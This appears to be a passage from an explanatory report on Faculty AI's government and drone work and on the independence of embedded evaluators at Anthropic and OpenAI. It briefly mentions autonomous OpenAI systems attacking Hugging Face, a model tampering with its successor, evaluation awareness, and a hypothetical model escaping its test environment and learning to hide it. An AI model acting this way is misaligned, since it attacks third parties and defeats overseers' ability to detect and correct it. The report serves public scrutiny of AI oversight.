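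Some of Faculty's defence work involved drones. In November 2023, about three weeks after the Taskforce contract ended, the simulation company Hadean (2023) announced a partnership with Faculty and cited Faculty's experience of putting AI models onto drones. They planned to work on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and "exploring autonomous swarming", in which groups of drones coordinate their own movements.

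This drew wide attention only in January 2025, when the Guardian and other outlets reported on the drone work alongside Faculty's role at AISI. Faculty was then halfway through the safeguards survey. Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* put the company's government contracts at at least £26.6 million, while Computing had earlier counted about £45 million over three years. AISI accounted for a small share of either total.

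According to Digital Watch's *Faculty AI develops AI for military drones*, critics, including Green Party members, saw a possible conflict of interest and worried that a company with so many government contracts and business ties to OpenAI and defence firms might give biased advice on AI safety. Faculty, which had not disclosed whether it worked on lethal drones, replied that it followed strict ethical policies and was committed to using AI safely. Van der Lem later told Coulter that many people had "treated it as an advert". He said that Faculty worked only with countries allied with the UK and let staff opt out of defence projects, and he estimated that dozens would opt out.

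These replies address whether the defence work is ethical, but they don't answer the charge of bias. That charge is fairly weak in the case of drones. AISI hired Faculty to study topics such as jailbreaking and fraud, and a contract for tracking objects from the air gives a company no obvious reason to test a chatbot less strictly. The charge would be stronger if the government asked Faculty how dangerous military AI is.

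Faculty's ties to AI developers are a more serious concern. It was a partner of OpenAI, and by March 2025 it and the French developer Mistral had also agreed to introduce each other to potential clients. AISI did not name the closed-source systems in the safeguards survey, but OpenAI makes some of the best known. If OpenAI's models were among them, Faculty was looking for weaknesses in a partner's product. AISI added no special terms to the order form, so any protection against this conflict had to come from the government's standard terms, Faculty's bid or AISI's own checks.

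Faculty also had a link to the department buying its services. Computing reported that the company had lent a member of staff to the office of Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge of DSIT, to give technical advice on AI policy. There is no evidence that this person influenced AISI's contracts.

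## Evaluators inside Anthropic, and the dispute over their independence

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty would lead a team of embedded evaluators at the company. Embedded evaluators are third parties who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. The agreement is with Accenture, Faculty's owner, and the main objection is that Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic.

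### What the companies announced

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators earlier that month in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies were under pressure to accept closer checks. Autonomous OpenAI systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the details shook the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

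Faculty's team is to test models and their safeguards, as outside evaluators already do. Embedded evaluators can also watch a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff. Anthropic expects this access to let them report incidents and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each "expect to invest" at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, though Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described this as a commitment. The money isn't Faculty's fee. Spread evenly, Accenture's $1 billion would come to about £150 million a year, more than three times Faculty's turnover in the year to March 2025, so it presumably covers hiring, training and software for far more than one team at Anthropic. Investors evidently liked the deal,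 as Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. The companies did not disclose the fee, the start date, the size of the team or the rules on what Faculty may publish. Anthropic said many details were still open.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the research nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's o1, was starting to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The update announced the new access only for METR, so it is unclear whether Faculty's team had started work inside the company. Faculty does not appear to have published any findings from Anthropic since.

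### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outside testers often received a model in its final form, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it, and a model that worked against its developer could do damage in that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on how the company runs the model. Someone who has only the model can't tell whether the company monitors every internal use, or what staff do when the monitoring raises an alarm. Apollo also points out that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which is known as evaluation awareness.

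Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment halfway through training. The company notices, retrains the model and gives the final version to an outside tester, who finds nothing wrong. An embedded evaluator could read the records of the escape, ask staff why nobody prevented it, and check whether the retraining removed the behaviour or just taught the model to hide it. Apollo says the Hugging Face incident arose so early in development that tests of a final version could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its reasoning is sound.

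Evaluators who share an office with the people they review may adopt their views, so any other ties between evaluator and company are more of a concern.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture on 9 December 2025, about a month before Accenture agreed to buy Faculty. Accenture was to set up a business group dedicated to Claude and train about 30,000 staff to use it. Tens of thousands of its developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called "our largest ever deployment".

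Anthropic said the companies also planned to sell a joint product to help heads of technology bring Claude Code into their software teams, along with services for banks, healthcare companies and governments. The two would share the cost of a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture, where they would design more products.

Accenture is therefore both a customer of Anthropic and a seller of its technology. Its role as a seller is the bigger problem, because sellers have more reason to play down faults that customers usually want to know about. If Faculty reported that Claude sometimes deceived its users, a bank might cancel a Claude project and Accenture would lose the consulting work. This incentive exists even if Anthropic never pressures Faculty.

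### The Forum's five conditions

On the day of the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter covers all frontier AI companies and does not mention Accenture. Some signatories work for METR, SecureBio or the nonprofit evaluator Transluce, which may all compete with Faculty for this kind of work. Still, a cautious reader would want most of the letter's conditions to apply to any auditor.

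| The Forum's condition | Do the public terms for Faculty meet it? |
|---|---|
| Independence from the AI company | No, because of Accenture's other business |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Mostly |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms | Unknown |
| Protection from retaliation | Unknown |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged staff | Partly promised, not confirmed |

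Accenture meets the ownership part of the independence condition because no frontier AI company owns it. The companies have not disclosed whether Faculty has full editorial control or whether any of its pay depends on its findings. The Forum also says that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate, and it is hard to see how Accenture could meet this requirement.

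Accenture's best defence is probably its size. The 30,000 staff due for Claude training are less than 4% of its workforce, and Anthropic is one of several strategic partners, so Accenture could survive a falling-out with Anthropic. But a dedicated business group and a multi-year partnership are significant in any ordinary sense, and the deal was large for Anthropic too.

One could also treat Faculty, rather than Accenture, as the evaluator. That would be more convincing if Accenture had put a barrier between Faculty and Accenture's Claude business, so that sales staff could not see or delay a report and evaluators' bonuses did not depend on Claude sales. The companies have not announced such a barrier, and Marc Warner's dual role at Faculty and Accenture would make one harder to maintain.

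Anthropic's October update includes its own independence requirements, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rule alone would not prohibit a joint sales business.

Anthropic does better at using several evaluators, since METR and SecureBio bring different expertise. SecureBio helped Faculty build ARES, its automated red-teaming system, so those two are not entirely independent of each other, but METR gives Anthropic a separate view. It is unclear whether the evaluators may publish their disagreements with one another.

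METR's terms give some idea of what Faculty might have agreed to. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model design details, according to the Ukrainian news report *Анthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

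METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment. That sounds broader than the categories reported in October, so separate terms may have applied.

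The Forum allows redactions that protect intellectual property or public safety, and Anthropic's reason may well qualify. But when the evidence is missing, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. That would be harder with a heavily redacted report from Faculty, because Faculty's owner sells the product.

**Retaliation.** The Forum wants evaluators to be confident that they will keep their funding after an unflattering report. A binding five-year plan could give them that confidence, but the companies have announced only an expectation. Anthropic could also retaliate by giving its joint projects to another consultancy, and a guarantee covering only the evaluation would not prevent that.

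Access "comparable to an employee's" is vaguer than what the Forum asks for, which is the access of senior employees who do similar risk assessments. An ordinary employee might not be able to see an unreleased model or its training records. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR staff received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Their access was roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. If Faculty gets the same access, it will come close to meeting the Forum's condition.

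### The case for Accenture, and who should pay

Anthropic agrees with part of the criticism. According to Stanciuc, it said in September that pooled or government funding would be better than paying the evaluator itself, but that neither existed yet. In a pooled system, AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose and pay the evaluators. No company could then reward an evaluator for a favorable report by renewing its contract.

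This would largely solve the problem of the fee, but the December 2025 partnership would remain. Accenture would still fail the Forum's independence condition even if a government paid for all of Faculty's time.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm understands how businesses and governments use AI (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). This knowledge helps with some tests. Someone who has installed AI at a bank knows which records and payment systems it can reach, and can write a more realistic test of what might go wrong. The knowledge is less useful for judging what happens during training, where embedded evaluators have the biggest advantage over outsiders. Accenture also gained it through the same sort of consulting that creates the conflict of interest. An independent evaluator could get some of it by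 hiring former consultants.

I think scale is a stronger argument. METR has six people at Anthropic. If every frontier company took on several embedded teams, the nonprofits would probably run short of staff. Faculty has about 400 people, and Accenture could pay to train many more, but probably few of them have tested a frontier model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Accenture may need years to build that expertise.

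### The nonprofits' own ties

The researcher Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that nonprofits, the obvious alternative if Accenture is too close to Anthropic, are not very independent either. Some of the billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluation organisations, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight and signed the letter, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

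A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the AI company at the time of the evaluation, but not about whether they recently left it or hope to join it. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this, but could still correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

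He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. This applies to Faculty as much as to any nonprofit, because an evaluator that takes no money may still go easy on a company that could refuse to invite it back.

Bak-Coleman doesn't discuss Accenture, and his argument doesn't establish Accenture's independence. A donor's investment in an AI company is usually a weaker influence than a joint business with that company, because the donor may take no interest in a particular report. An employee's job talks with an AI company are a more direct conflict, but an evaluator can take that employee off the project, while Accenture can't remove its partnership with Anthropic as easily.

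Under METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a sensible test for both kinds of organisation. Most people would probably trust Faculty's report on Claude less if they learned that Faculty's parent company sells services built on Claude. Many would also doubt an evaluator who was seeking a job at Anthropic.

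### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chose a different group when it began its own programme on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. None is a large consultancy. Some published their terms, so their arrangements are easier to judge than Faculty's.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most explicit terms. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted report.

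Apollo's agreement is longer and covers more of a model's development, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's team will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, both in training and in internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes an unusual rule that Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

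| Evaluator | Team and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Undisclosed | Comparable to an employee's | Undisclosed |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and records | Two reports, with possible redactions |
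| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | One report, covering released models only |

METR will also look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, also invested in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire's independence is therefore open to question too.

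OpenAI's critics complained mostly about access. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantial, which could discourage people who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

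On paper, Faculty has better access than OpenAI's assessors but less clear terms. Anthropic and Accenture could clarify much of this by disclosing Faculty's contract terms, including its rights to publish and any barrier between its evaluators and Accenture's Claude business. This would not reveal anything sensitive about the models.
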